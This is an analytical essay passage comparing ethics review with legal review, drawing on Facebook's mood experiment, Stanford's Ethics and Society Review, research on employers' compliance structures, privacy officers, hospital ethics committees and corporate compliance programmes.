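Federal research rules did not apply to Facebook because it received no federal research funding and had no plans to seek approval for a drug or medical device, as Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* explained. Cornell University, where Jeffrey Hancock, one of the Facebook study's authors, was a professor, did have to follow those rules. Cornell's statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. Cornell's board concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research and that the university did not need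 to review the study. By then Facebook had already run the experiment, according to *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*.

The one ethics board involved ruled only on jurisdiction and did not decide whether a company may try to change people's moods without asking them. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. The journal repeated that claim in a notice about the ethical questions, which Retraction Watch quotes.

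Even the broader rules that the government considered and rejected decades earlier would not have covered a company with no federal research money. The 1979 draft would have extended board review to privately funded studies, but only at institutions that received department money for human research. Fewer than 100 of the more than 500 commenters addressed the extension, and most of those opposed it. Some argued that it would intrude on academic freedom or amount to unconstitutional prior restraint. HHS dropped the extension after its lawyers found no clear mandate for it in the National Research Act.

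### What Facebook built afterwards

Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, wrote in *Research at Facebook* (October 2014) that the company should have considered ways to answer its question without an experiment. He also thought the study would have benefited from review by a wider and more senior group. Facebook introduced training and a review panel drawn from its research, engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Proposals about particular groups of people or deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would go through enhanced review before work could begin.

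A Petrie-Flom Center commentary (2014) argued that outsiders could not tell whether Facebook's new panel was an ethical improvement without knowing much more about its members and process, including whether the company's law, privacy and policy staff had any training in research ethics. It also argued that more review is not always better, since ethics committees sometimes approve bad studies and obstruct good ones.

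*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) answered some of these questions two years later. Every proposal went first to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics, who could quickly approve routine work such as testing the color of a button. The lead sent sensitive proposals to a group of five people with experience in research, research ethics, law and policy. A study could begin only when all five agreed that its benefits to Facebook, its users and society were clear and that the group had dealt with the possible downsides. All five were employees, and Facebook declined to identify them, according to the Benton Institute.

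This was a merged review, though an unusual one. A member with ethical concerns but no legal ones could hold up a study, so a lawyer's approval did not end the discussion, at least on paper. The emotion experiment would clearly have qualified for the group's attention. But Jackman does not report how many studies the group changed or refused, and members may find it awkward to be the one who says no to colleagues. Federal rules did not stop the group from considering long-range harm to society, but the risks Jackman lists (privacy, security and effects on vulnerable populations) are fairly close to those a university board would consider.

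Judging companies by the studies they publish poses another problem. The public learned about Facebook's experiment because the company published it. A commentator named Meslin told Relias Media that other social platforms were probably running similar experiments and that criticism of Facebook could lead companies to do such research in secret.

### Stanford's second review

Stanford tried to cover the missing harms with a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Bernstein and colleagues, who created it, describe its first year. A large university AI institute agreed not to release grant money until researchers had completed the review. The panel's creators tied the review to funding because most AI research at Stanford did not go before the IRB, but researchers usually needed money.

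Applicants submitted each proposal with a statement about risks to society, to groups within it and to the world. They also had to name principles for reducing those risks and show how their design followed them. The creators added this second part because early applicants had tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The institute judged scientific merit as usual and sent the ESR only the proposals it wanted to fund.

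At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from roughly the applicant's field and one with a different perspective. The panel included philosophers, historians and sociologists as well as computer scientists and medical faculty. Each reader rated their concern from one to five, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. Applicants received the first round of comments without the readers' names, which made it easier to criticize a colleague. The ESR could recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision.

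The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the seed grants to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, possible misuse and unrepresentative data.

Researchers on one large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would focus on those who were easiest to keep. The researchers agreed to design the tutors assuming a teacher would be in the room, to test them with diverse groups, and to consult experts on educational equity throughout.

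A seed project on sensing stress at work produced a weaker result. The applicants recognized that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for design features, the applicants explained how they would protect the data, but not what would happen once someone commercialized the technology. The panel eventually accepted a promise to explain in every paper what the privacy protections were and why they mattered. That may influence other researchers, but it won't stop an employer from using the technology for surveillance.

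Researchers liked the process. Of those who answered a survey, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Many of them wanted more guidance than the panel had given. Even so, this is limited evidence that the review reduced harm:

- Researchers from 12 of the 35 seed projects did not answer the survey, and the survey left out the large grants, where the panel had intervened most.
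- Nobody measured applicants' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied partly because the program included an ethics review.
- The survey measured perceived influence, and the case studies describe promises made before the research began. Neither shows what happened to the people whom the panel wanted to protect.

The ESR gives the coverage claim some support. A panel with a different remit raised harms that the university's IRB would have left aside, and some researchers changed their plans as a result. It is much weaker evidence for *separate* review, because Stanford brought in different reviewers, broadened the question and gave the panel control over the timing of a grant, all at once. An IRB with the same question and influence over funding might have done as well.

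### Widen the board's remit or start another review?

The three reviews differ in which projects they see and which harms they consider.

| | US review board | Facebook's extended group, 2016 | Stanford's ESR, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects it sees | Research on human subjects that federal rules cover, minus exemptions | Sensitive proposals, plus any that a research lead sends | AI proposals that the institute wants to fund |
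| Harms it considers | Risks to subjects | Privacy, security and effects on vulnerable people, among others | Risks to society, groups within it and the world |
| Who can stop a project | The board or the institution's officials | Any of the five members | The institute, after hearing the ESR's recommendation |

The case for widening the board's remit is that boards already exist and can stop a study, while a new panel would have to win that power. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* argues that boards should extend their work to the effects of AI-assisted portable brain scanners on society. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* makes the more modest proposal that researchers state, before development begins, what their system does, for whom and in what setting, and which decisions nobody should base on its outputs. A board could then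 consider the risk that an institution will misuse the system. This would bring some later uses into the discussion, but only in studies that have human subjects.

People oppose widening the review partly because boards may not have the capacity for it. The boards that Lidz and colleagues recorded often skipped the comparison of risks with benefits, and including effects on society would make that comparison harder. Some people also doubt that boards could judge social effects consistently. One commenter on the 1979 draft complained that even weighing risks to subjects required a value judgment that would vary between boards. Boards would probably disagree much more about the social effects of face recognition.

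Another objection is that formal review encourages the wrong attitude. *Beyond Research Ethics* argues that advance applications can lead to box-ticking and make ethics look like a task scientists can hand to specialists. Bernstein and colleagues think the ESR can avoid some of this because it has no regulations to satisfy and can revise its methods with experience. In time, though, it could develop the same faults. Its researchers asked for more structure, and its creators planned to add a list of common problems to the instructions, which would help newcomers but could also become a checklist.

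Funders and conferences can also ask researchers about these harms. The US National Science Foundation, UK Research and Innovation and the European Commission's Horizon 2020 program all asked applicants about the impact of their work. But according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), funders in all three places tended to word their criteria around public benefit, which gave applicants little incentive to mention harm. Asking about effects on society is therefore not enough. The ESR asked specifically about risks and required applicants to do more than name them.

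AI conferences have asked about harm more directly, but only once the research is finished and the team has already chosen its data and methods. This is why Bernstein and colleagues wanted the discussion to happen before projects were funded. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted several papers on ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. ICLR's organizers screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of such reviews looked at single rounds or at ethical practice in general, and did not examine whether the reviews shape research.

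AI developers have more freedom than university boards to consider harms that the law leaves out. The Common Rule directs boards to set aside long-range effects, but it doesn't bind a company doing privately funded research, and a law that requires a company to assess certain harms need not stop it from assessing others. Microsoft's research arm has run an ethics program since 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could give such reviews influence by tying them to something teams need, such as permission to hire. A product team that might otherwise ignore a memo about dependent adults would then have to respond to it.

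## How legal risk changes the questions an organisation asks

A memo about dependent adults may get a response from a product team, but it may also become evidence in a lawsuit. That legal risk affects who reads the memo, how its author words it and whether she writes it at all.

Suppose a researcher working on the companion mode warns her manager that some lonely adults will come to depend on it. The manager, unsure what to do, asks the legal department. The lawyer knows that few statutes would prohibit a feature for adults, so she asks who might sue and what the company could show a court. A warning to users, a tested crisis protocol and a note that staff had discussed the problem would help. The product team provides them and the lawyer closes the file.

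The researcher asked whether the dependence was harmful, but the company considered whether it could defend itself. Everyone did their job competently, but nobody decided whether the dependence was acceptable. The warning may help some users, but the team chose it because it would look good in court. As a result, the team may never have considered a change that would help more, such as removing the pleas for reassurance.

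### How employers shaped civil rights law

Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes the same change across a whole field of law. She developed it to explain why racial and sexual inequality at work persisted fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Privacy Law's False Promise*, by the legal scholar Ari Waldman (2020), sets out Edelman's argument in stages.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment, but it doesn't define discrimination or tell employers how to prevent it. Personnel managers and company lawyers had to turn the ban into instructions, and they mostly saw their goal as reducing the risk of a lawsuit.

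Employers then built structures that outsiders could see, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These ideas spread quickly as professionals shared them with colleagues at other companies.

The structures changed what the law meant in practice. An employee who believes she lost a promotion because of her sex usually complains to a company officer before she goes to court. Company staff then decide whether her experience counts as discrimination, and they may well treat it as a personality conflict with her boss instead.

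In the last stage, courts accept the structures as proof. Judges at first mentioned that an employer had a grievance procedure, then treated it as relevant evidence, and eventually some treated its existence as enough. The Supreme Court encouraged this in 1986 by suggesting that a well-designed procedure could help an employer fight a harassment claim. In 1998 it went further and created a formal defense for employers who had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help offered. This gave employers a legal reason to build more procedures, whether or not the procedures reduced harassment.

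None of this requires bad faith, and some structures work. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) cites research showing that hiring and promotion goals with timetables increased the number of women and minority managers when someone held the employer to them, while diversity training and networking programs did little. A judge who asks only whether a program exists will treat effective and ineffective programs alike.

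### What judges did with the structures

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last stage on a representative sample of federal court opinions on discrimination from the Act's first 35 years. It counted a judge as deferring only if she treated a structure as evidence against discrimination without seriously examining whether it was adequate. District court judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. Appeals court judges deferred in none before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

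One of the cases shows how far deference could go. A woman sued over harassment, and her employer pointed to its complaint procedure. The procedure required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and included no promise against retaliation. Both flaws went against federal guidelines. The court acknowledged the first but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

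Krieger and her co-authors then asked whether deference affected who won. Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the 989 opinions. With other factors held constant, each structure to which a judge deferred cut the odds of an employee's victory by about two-thirds, which would lower a 43% chance to about 20%. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate cut the odds by about 70%, so a structure accepted without examination helped the employer nearly as much.

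The effect remained about the same when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge, and when they separately analyzed 450 rulings on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where judges must draw inferences in the employee's favor. This makes it less likely that judges first decided an employee had a weak case and then mentioned the employer's policy as a convenient reason. But the researchers could not observe which employers had actually discriminated, so some of the employers who won with unexamined policies may have deserved to win.

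Judges could also choose to examine how a company applied its policy. In 1986 a woman sued Mississippi Power & Light after it refused to promote her, citing its rule against nepotism because her husband worked there. The court ruled in her favour, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there and that promoting her would not have broken it.

### Waldman's interviews with privacy staff

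Waldman thinks privacy law is going the same way. He interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers, attended industry conferences and studied the products that vendors sell to help companies comply.

Much of Waldman's evidence concerns the word "risk". Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has to consider the risks its data processing poses to *people*. The lawyers and privacy professionals he interviewed at two conferences knew this. But one deputy general counsel said that many of the privacy programs he had seen were "more based on organizational risks, like the risk of a fine or lawsuits". A lawyer at a large firm agreed that privacy programs often turn into this.

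Whether a company focuses on legal risk or on harm to people can change what it does. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. A company worried about its customers would ask what could happen to them if the data leaked or someone misused it, while one worried about fines would ask for the smallest change that satisfies a regulator. An impact assessment should identify threats to people's privacy and ways to reduce them, but it can become a document that the company keeps in case of an investigation.

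Some engineers described reviews that had little effect on their designs. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three interviewees had the impression that the privacy team didn't really want to get in the way.

These interviews show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Waldman found some interviewees through other interviewees, and several had left the companies they described. His later book, *Industry Unbound* (2021), draws on 125 interviews over four years, according to Paul Ohm's 2022 Jotwell review. The book describes an "access trap", in which privacy staff learn to raise only some of their objections because colleagues may stop consulting someone who objects to everything. An ethics reviewer could face the same pressure even if no lawyer were involved.

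Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, disagrees with Waldman's overall verdict. In TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, he wrote that many privacy laws and company programs are generally good, though he accepted that they have significant shortcomings. Waldman's argument also faces a difficulty, because calling a privacy program merely symbolic requires an idea of what real protection would be, and privacy scholars disagree about that.

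Waldman sees some value in talking about the company's risk. A possible fine of 4% of global revenue gets executives' attention and can get privacy staff into important meetings. He also considers the process unfinished in privacy law, where courts and regulators have not deferred to company structures as much as they have in employment law.

### The lawyer's position

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most states base their own, a company's lawyer represents the company, not its executives, employees or users. If a researcher confides in the lawyer, the company decides what happens to the information, even if the researcher feels that the lawyer represents them.

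Rule 2.1 lets the lawyer refer to moral, economic and social factors as well as law in her advice. But in practice, she also has to stay useful to the managers she advises. Waldman cites a study in which company lawyers routinely used their expertise to advance their employers' financial interests and tried to make their advice "more palatable to businesspeople".

She also has to think about documents. In a US civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant records, including emails and chat messages. If the companion mode harms someone, the plaintiff can use the researcher's memo to argue that the company knew about the danger and released the feature anyway. That can affect whether the company is liable and, in some cases, whether it pays punitive damages.

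When a statute requires a company to assess a risk, failing to record the assessment is itself a violation. No such penalty applies to risks the statute doesn't cover, so a cautious manager may conclude that it is safer not to write about them. A researcher learns to raise her concern by phone, or to write that the team should "consider user wellbeing" when she means that thousands of people may become dependent. Either way, the next team has a less useful record to learn from.

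This is not always good legal advice. A court may ask what a company *should* have known, so ignorance isn't a reliable defense. A developer would struggle to claim surprise about dependence when researchers have published trials on it. A record of careful review could help the company, but a lawyer can picture that benefit less easily than a jury reading one alarming sentence from a memo.

Attorney-client privilege partly addresses this problem. It protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, and in *Upjohn* (1981) the Supreme Court applied it to employees' communications with company lawyers. A researcher can therefore tell a lawyer frankly what worries her. But the privilege covers what she told the lawyer, not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still ask for her test results. Copying a lawyer on an email doesn't by itself make it privileged, and the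 company can lose the protection by sharing the advice with outsiders.

To keep legal advice privileged, lawyers restrict who sees it. The company's outside advisers will probably not see it, nor will many of the staff who could fix the problem it describes. The most candid account of a risk may therefore be one that almost nobody working on the product can read.

Legal privilege also gives a merged office a reason to turn ethical questions into legal ones, because it protects a discussion only if the discussion serves a legal purpose. Asking whether someone could sue over a release probably qualifies, but asking whether the release is wrong may not. A separate ethics office would have less reason to rephrase its questions, but separating the reviews could still make matters worse in this respect, because a plaintiff could obtain the ethics office's records more easily, and a company worried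 about this might tell its staff to write less.

Fear of lawsuits also makes lawyers powerful, because an executive who overrules a lawyer is knowingly taking a legal risk. Under Rule 1.13, a lawyer who knows of a violation of law likely to cause the company substantial injury must normally report it to higher authority, and to the board if necessary. An ethics reviewer has no such professional duty to cite. At some companies, the lawyer may therefore be the only reviewer who can stop a launch.

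This duty is weakest for risks the law doesn't cover, because it depends on a legal violation and on injury to the company. A lawyer who dislikes the companion mode on ethical grounds can still warn, perhaps sincerely, of lawsuits under broad consumer protection laws. It is hard to know how often lawyers stop products this way, partly because their advice is privileged.

### Hospital ethics committees

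Fear of lawsuits also shaped hospital ethics committees, which, unlike institutional review boards, have no federal regulations governing their decisions. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that Karen Ann Quinlan, who was in a persistent vegetative state, had a right to refuse treatment. Her parents wanted her ventilator removed, but her physicians would not act without an assurance that nobody could sue them. The court therefore gave the physicians immunity if a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state".

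*Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts* (Annas and Grodin, 2016) points out that the committee's real task was to make a medical forecast. New Jersey's committees became "prognosis committees", with only neurologists and neurosurgeons as members. They were asked about the patient's chances of recovery instead of whether to let her die, because legal immunity depended on the prognosis.

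No other state gave committees this power, but some hospitals liked the idea of settling conflicts out of court. According to Annas and Grodin, once an expert committee agrees that a plan is consistent with good clinical practice, the chance of a successful lawsuit is close to zero. Most committees can only advise, but some physicians who have worked with Annas and Grodin find the advice extremely difficult to refuse, because a patient who did badly after the physician rejected it might sue. Annas and Grodin suspect that some physicians avoid consulting a committee for this reason.

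A committee of the American Hospital Association once recommended that every ethics committee have at least three lawyers: one for the hospital, one for the committee and one to give neutral advice. Annas, a lawyer, and Grodin, a physician, are glad this view did not prevail. They want ethics committees to concentrate on policy and education, and to leave legal questions to the hospital's lawyers and the courts.

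A hospital ethics committee that practices law gives the hospital "ethical cover", a phrase from the title of a column by Annas (1991), *Ethics Committees: From Ethical Comfort to Ethical Cover*. Managers can present the committee's approval as an ethical judgment even if its members were mainly thinking about liability.

In the Quinlan case, though, legal cover did some good. The court had already decided that the patient had a right to refuse treatment, and the physicians' fear of a lawsuit was the obstacle. A committee that reduces such fears can help people do what they already believe is right. *The Hastings Center Project on Imperiled Newborns* describes committees with many functions. They can be "instruments of institutional risk management", but can also strengthen the position of nurses or parents who disagree with a physician.

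Blake (1992) argues in *The Hospital Ethics Committee* that in a society without shared moral views, a committee has no good reason to adopt any particular view but can't do its job properly without one. This makes it harder for committees to stick to ethics, because the law at least gives members a common standard. Blake's alternative is casuistry, or reasoning from one concrete case to another instead of from general principles. An AI developer could try this by keeping a file of past launch decisions, but a plaintiff could request that file.

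Annas and Grodin rely mostly on their own experience, much of it at one large urban hospital, and they don't compare committees that practiced law with committees that avoided it. They also report that ethics committees have had no measurable role in improving care at the end of life. Keeping a committee away from legal work may protect its purpose but doesn't guarantee that the committee will achieve much.

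### When vague rules led to judgment beyond the law

The strongest evidence against this gloomy picture comes from the field Waldman criticizes. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whose peers considered them leaders. American privacy law was weak and patchy at the time, so one might have expected these officers to do little.

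The corporate privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed treated the law as a minimum. Some described themselves as stewards of other people's data and saw their main task as keeping the trust of customers, employees and society. The debate over privacy had long concentrated on procedures, such as notifying users and getting their consent. Bamberger and Mulligan found growing attention to whether a use of data would violate consumers' expectations, a question closer to ethical judgment.

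Their book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), extended the research to Europe. They told Solove in an interview that they spoke to privacy officers, engineers and others at companies in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They found the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, which have very different cultures and legal systems but both had relatively ambiguous regulation. France and Spain had more detailed rules, and companies there tended towards compliance processes that were less a part of the business.

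In some companies, privacy officers used legal pressure to ask broader questions, so such pressure does not always narrow judgment. An officer who doesn't know exactly what a regulator will object to has a practical reason to think about what would upset customers.

Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, since Title VII was also vague, and so were the federal signals that pushed research ethics boards into paperwork. The evidence of compliance that an enforcer accepts probably matters more. Employers could show a court a grievance procedure, and universities could show an auditor their ethics boards' minutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which took on US privacy under its general power to police unfair and deceptive practices, developed its demands case by case, so a company could not be sure that any particular procedure would protect it.

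That explanation fits only a few cases, and the FTC's record is mixed. Its settlements often require companies to set up privacy programs and submit regular outside assessments, but Waldman argues that some of these assessments have become mere symbols of compliance. The agency also brought only about ten privacy cases a year, by its own count. Bamberger and Mulligan also credit privacy advocates, the media and market pressure, which could embarrass a company that had broken no clear rule.

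The effect of the officers' rank is less clear. A privacy officer who can take a concern to senior executives or the board should find it easier to go beyond the rules. But Bamberger and Mulligan chose people with strong reputations for their US study, nine by Waldman's count. Without a comparison group of officers who lacked such access, nobody can separate its effect from that of talent or of working for a company that already cared about privacy.

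Later research agrees only in part. Ohm calls Waldman's book a "respectful corrective" to Bamberger and Mulligan's more optimistic conclusions. The disagreement may partly reflect timing, because the American interviews took place before the GDPR and California's privacy law required companies to follow many more procedures. If detailed rules encourage box-checking, as the comparison with France and Spain suggests, American practice may have worsened since 2011. Neither side measured whether customers ended up with more privacy.

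Waldman's research on engineers suggests that both accounts could be accurate. Privacy officers often thought about trust, while many engineers thought about giving users choices. Engineers also tended to make privacy decisions as they went along, often putting speed and efficiency first. A privacy officer with good judgment and the board's support could therefore still have little influence on the product. If AI developers work similarly, an ethics reviewer would need a place in design meetings as well as access to the board.

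## What studies of corporate ethics and compliance programmes found

Most large American companies run a single program for law and ethics, usually with a written code, staff training and a phone line for reporting misconduct. Companies have done this for decades, but studies of these programs provide little evidence on whether combining the two subjects weakens ethical judgment. Researchers have surveyed employees and counted violations, but they have mostly compared one joint program with another or with no program, and have rarely studied companies that kept law and ethics apart.

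### The discount on criminal fines

Companies adopted these programs partly because of a sentencing rule. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges consult at sentencing, added a chapter on organizations. According to the Commission's own history, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a convicted company pays a larger fine if its leaders took part in the crime or tolerated it, and a smaller one if it had an effective program for preventing crime.

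To set a company's fine, a judge starts with a base fine, often what the company gained or its victims lost, and multiplies it by a figure that depends on a culpability score. Krawiec (2003) explains in *Cosmetic Compliance* that an effective program takes three points off the score, which can cut the fine by up to 60%. For a company with the standard starting score and a base fine of $10 million, the possible fine would fall from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. Environmental and health regulators soon copied the idea of rewarding such programs, and prosecutors began to consider a company's program when deciding whether to charge the company at all.

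Chapter Eight of the U.S. sentencing guidelines originally asked for a program to prevent and detect violations of law, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission added ethics in 2004. The Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight* (2004) presents the change as a strengthening of the old criteria, partly in response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Since then, a company that wants a reduced fine for having a program has had to promote a culture that "encourages ethical conduct and a commitment to compliance with the law" (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program*, 2013).

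But the guidelines don't define ethical conduct, and the periodic risk assessment they require concerns the risk of crime. A company can complete that assessment without asking whether a lawful product hurts its customers. The 2004 revision therefore added ethics to the program's title and culture but didn't require companies to look for harms the law doesn't cover.

In the first thirty years of the US sentencing guidelines for organizations, judges sentenced 4,946 organizations, and only 11 received the discount for having an effective compliance and ethics programme. About nine in ten had no programme. Judges also applied the guidelines' fine rules to only about half of the organizations, so the others could not have benefited from the discount.

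Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective programme may contribute to a company's prosecution. The sentencing data can't show this because they cover only convicted organizations. Seventy percent of those organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and many small firms have no formal programme whether or not they break the law. Prosecutors may also drop or settle cases against companies with good programmes, which would keep those companies out of the data.

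Maurice Stucke, a law professor, doubts that we can learn much from such settlements. In *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* (2014), he notes that 45 of 57 settlement agreements examined by the Government Accountability Office required the company to improve its program, so prosecutors evidently didn't think most of those programs were good enough. But only the Justice Department knows how often it has dropped a case because the company had a good program, and it doesn't publish the figures.

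### Rule-based and values-based programs

Two programmes with the same parts can feel very different to employees. One may focus on what the law forbids and how the company will catch offenders, while another may start from what the company believes it owes to customers and staff, with managers expected to act on it.

In *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994), Lynn Paine, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued for an "integrity-based" approach to ethics. It keeps the concern for law but makes managers responsible for ethical behavior and builds the company's values into daily operations. Her argument opposes leaving ethics to the lawyers, but it gives little support for a separate ethics office. In an AI company that followed her approach, the manager of the companion mode would be expected to worry about dependent users before any reviewer raised the subject.

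Five years later, two surveys gave her view some support. In *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999) surveyed employees at six large American companies about their employer's program and what they saw at work. A values-based approach did best. Important parts of it included leaders who cared about ethics, fair treatment of employees, and policies that matched what the company actually did. Employees who thought the program was effective in these ways also reported less misconduct, more willingness to give managers bad news, and better decisions.

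Treviño and colleagues found that ethics and compliance programmes did worst where employees believed the programme existed only to protect top management from blame, or where the company expected unquestioning obedience. If engineers come to think that a merged legal and ethics office reviews their work mainly to keep executives out of court, they may stop telling it about problems, including legal ones.

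Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, surveyed employees at a large financial services company. Employees who saw the program as an expression of ethical values scored better on seven outcomes. Those who saw it as oriented towards compliance also scored better, but on only four.

Everyone in the second survey worked for the same company, under what was officially the same program. An employee with a fair boss may have thought the program was about values, while a colleague with an unfair boss thought it was about surveillance. The survey may therefore have partly measured how good people's bosses were, which a company can't change by rewriting its ethics code.

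Both surveys also relied on employees to describe the program and its results. Employees who like their employer tend to rate both favorably, and those who are angry with it tend to rate both poorly, so the ratings can be correlated even if the program has no effect. Employees don't see well-hidden fraud, so the surveys would miss it. A good program might even increase reported misconduct, because trained staff recognize misconduct that they would previously have ignored.

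Each survey also questioned people at only one point in time, so it can't show whether a values-based program improved behavior or whether companies with decent managers found it easier to adopt one. For these reasons, the lawyer Killingsworth (2012) overstates the evidence in *Modeling the Message* when he writes that a program's orientation has been "proven to dramatically affect" compliance and the reporting of misconduct. The surveys make this plausible but are far from proving it.

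Results over time were less encouraging. According to Stucke, the business ethics scholar Muel Kaptein found that American programs had more components in 2008 than in 2004, but employees reported no significant change in any of the seven aspects of ethical culture he measured.

### What happened when researchers counted violations

Government records avoid some of the problems with surveys because they don't depend on whether an employee likes the company. Krawiec found only three large studies that used such records to test programs like those in the guidelines. None showed that the programs deterred illegal conduct.

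The oldest of these studies, by Cash Mathews (1987), compared the ethics codes of 485 corporations with the civil and administrative actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980. It found little relationship between the two. Some kinds of code, such as those that mentioned the company's reputation, were associated with more violations. Mathews suggested that law-abiding companies may feel less need to convince others of their good name.

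In the most recent of the three, McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) compared companies' programs with their violations of federal workplace safety rules over time. The programs closely resembled those the guidelines recommend. According to Krawiec, the programs made no difference to violations overall, and companies with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeat violations, the kinds managers are most likely to know about. McKendall and her colleagues speculated that some companies might be using their programs to hide management's involvement or to reduce liability for deliberate lawbreaking.

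The data don't establish this accusation. A company that inspectors have caught repeatedly has a strong reason to build a program, so the violations may have come first. Companies may also have designed their programs to stop bribery or price-fixing, and such programs would do little to get dangerous machines repaired. Official records also omit violations that no inspector found. Even so, if these programs had a large effect on lawbreaking in general, it is surprising that no effect appeared in the data. Companies with declining profits did have more violations, so commercial pressure may matter more than the contents of an ethics program.

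Australian research falls in between. Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen (2009), in *Corporate Compliance Systems*, used a survey of 999 large businesses about competition and consumer protection law. Businesses with more extensive formal compliance systems managed compliance better in practice, but managers' commitment and resources also mattered a great deal. Because the businesses were describing themselves, the study has the same weakness as the employee surveys.

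Kaptein's later survey, of 5,065 employees of US companies, is the most favorable to formal programs. Employees saw less unethical behavior in organizations that had a program, and still less where the program had more of the nine components he examined. Policies that held people accountable had the strongest relationship with lower levels of unethical behavior, while screening job applicants had none. Having an ethics officer or office was related to behavior only indirectly, through other parts of the program, which suggests that appointing an ethics officer is not enough on its own.

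Employees report benefits that enforcement records don't show, perhaps partly because the surveys cover a good deal of behavior that is wrong but legal, or too minor to interest an agency. A program could reduce bullying and padded expenses without preventing the frauds that executives commit. That would be worrying at an AI developer, since executives make the largest decisions about releases.

The separate parts of a program have mixed records too:

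- **Codes.** Kaptein found 79 studies of whether business codes work. About a third found that they did, another third found no significant relationship, and the rest found a weak or mixed one. In interviews with 57 employees of four large Canadian companies, which Krawiec describes, hardly anyone could name an occasion when the code had changed what they did.
- **Training.** *Ethics Interventions* reviews six meta-analyses published from 1990 to 2019 and describes ethics training as "minimally to moderately effective". Companies often don't know which they have bought. A business school teacher interviewed by Brunswick Group complained that leaders judge training by the percentage of staff who complete it, which he compared to judging his teaching by the share of exams he had returned.

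Antitrust training does not always prevent price-fixing. Some antitrust lawyers told a researcher cited by Stucke that they had found training binders in the offices of people in price-fixing cartels. One cartel member had attended a session on antitrust law the previous month.

This evidence weakens a popular argument for merger, that ethics will gain force by joining an established compliance program, because a program without much effect on lawbreaking would not add much force. The evidence doesn't show that a separate ethics office would do better, since most of these studies never examined one.

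### Should the compliance officer answer to the general counsel?

American regulators have argued about separation for years, but mostly about separating a company's chief compliance officer from its general counsel rather than legal review from ethical judgment. The general counsel, the company's top lawyer, defends it against accusations, while the compliance officer looks for violations and tries to correct them. A compliance officer who works for the general counsel therefore reports violations to someone whose job is to limit the legal damage from them.

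Suppose a compliance officer discovers that sales staff are making illegal claims about a drug. She may want to stop the sales, question the staff and tell the government. The general counsel may want to keep the findings confidential until outside lawyers have assessed the company's legal risk. Both positions are reasonable, but if the general counsel controls the compliance officer's pay and budget, the chief executive may hear only the general counsel's view.

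The inspector general at the US Department of Health and Human Services, who investigates fraud against public health programs, has taken the firmest position on separating compliance from the legal department. Its 1998 guidance for hospitals warned of risks in placing compliance under the general counsel. *General Compliance Program Guidance*, the November 2023 version, recommends that the compliance officer report either to the board or to the chief executive with independent access to the board. The officer should neither lead the legal department nor report to it. The guidance is voluntary, but a health company that ignores it may have to explain why if something goes wrong.

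In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle criminal and civil claims that it had illegally promoted several drugs, including the painkiller Bextra. An accompanying agreement with the inspector general required Pfizer's chief compliance officer to report to the chief executive and barred the general counsel and the chief financial officer from holding the job. Pfizer had signed a similar agreement over a different drug in 2004, so it already had a compliance program.

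The Justice Department is less prescriptive. The September 2024 version of its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* tells prosecutors to ask where the compliance function is housed, to whom it reports and whether it has enough independence from management. It lists the legal department as one possible location. It also tells prosecutors to ask how a company manages the risks of the AI it uses.

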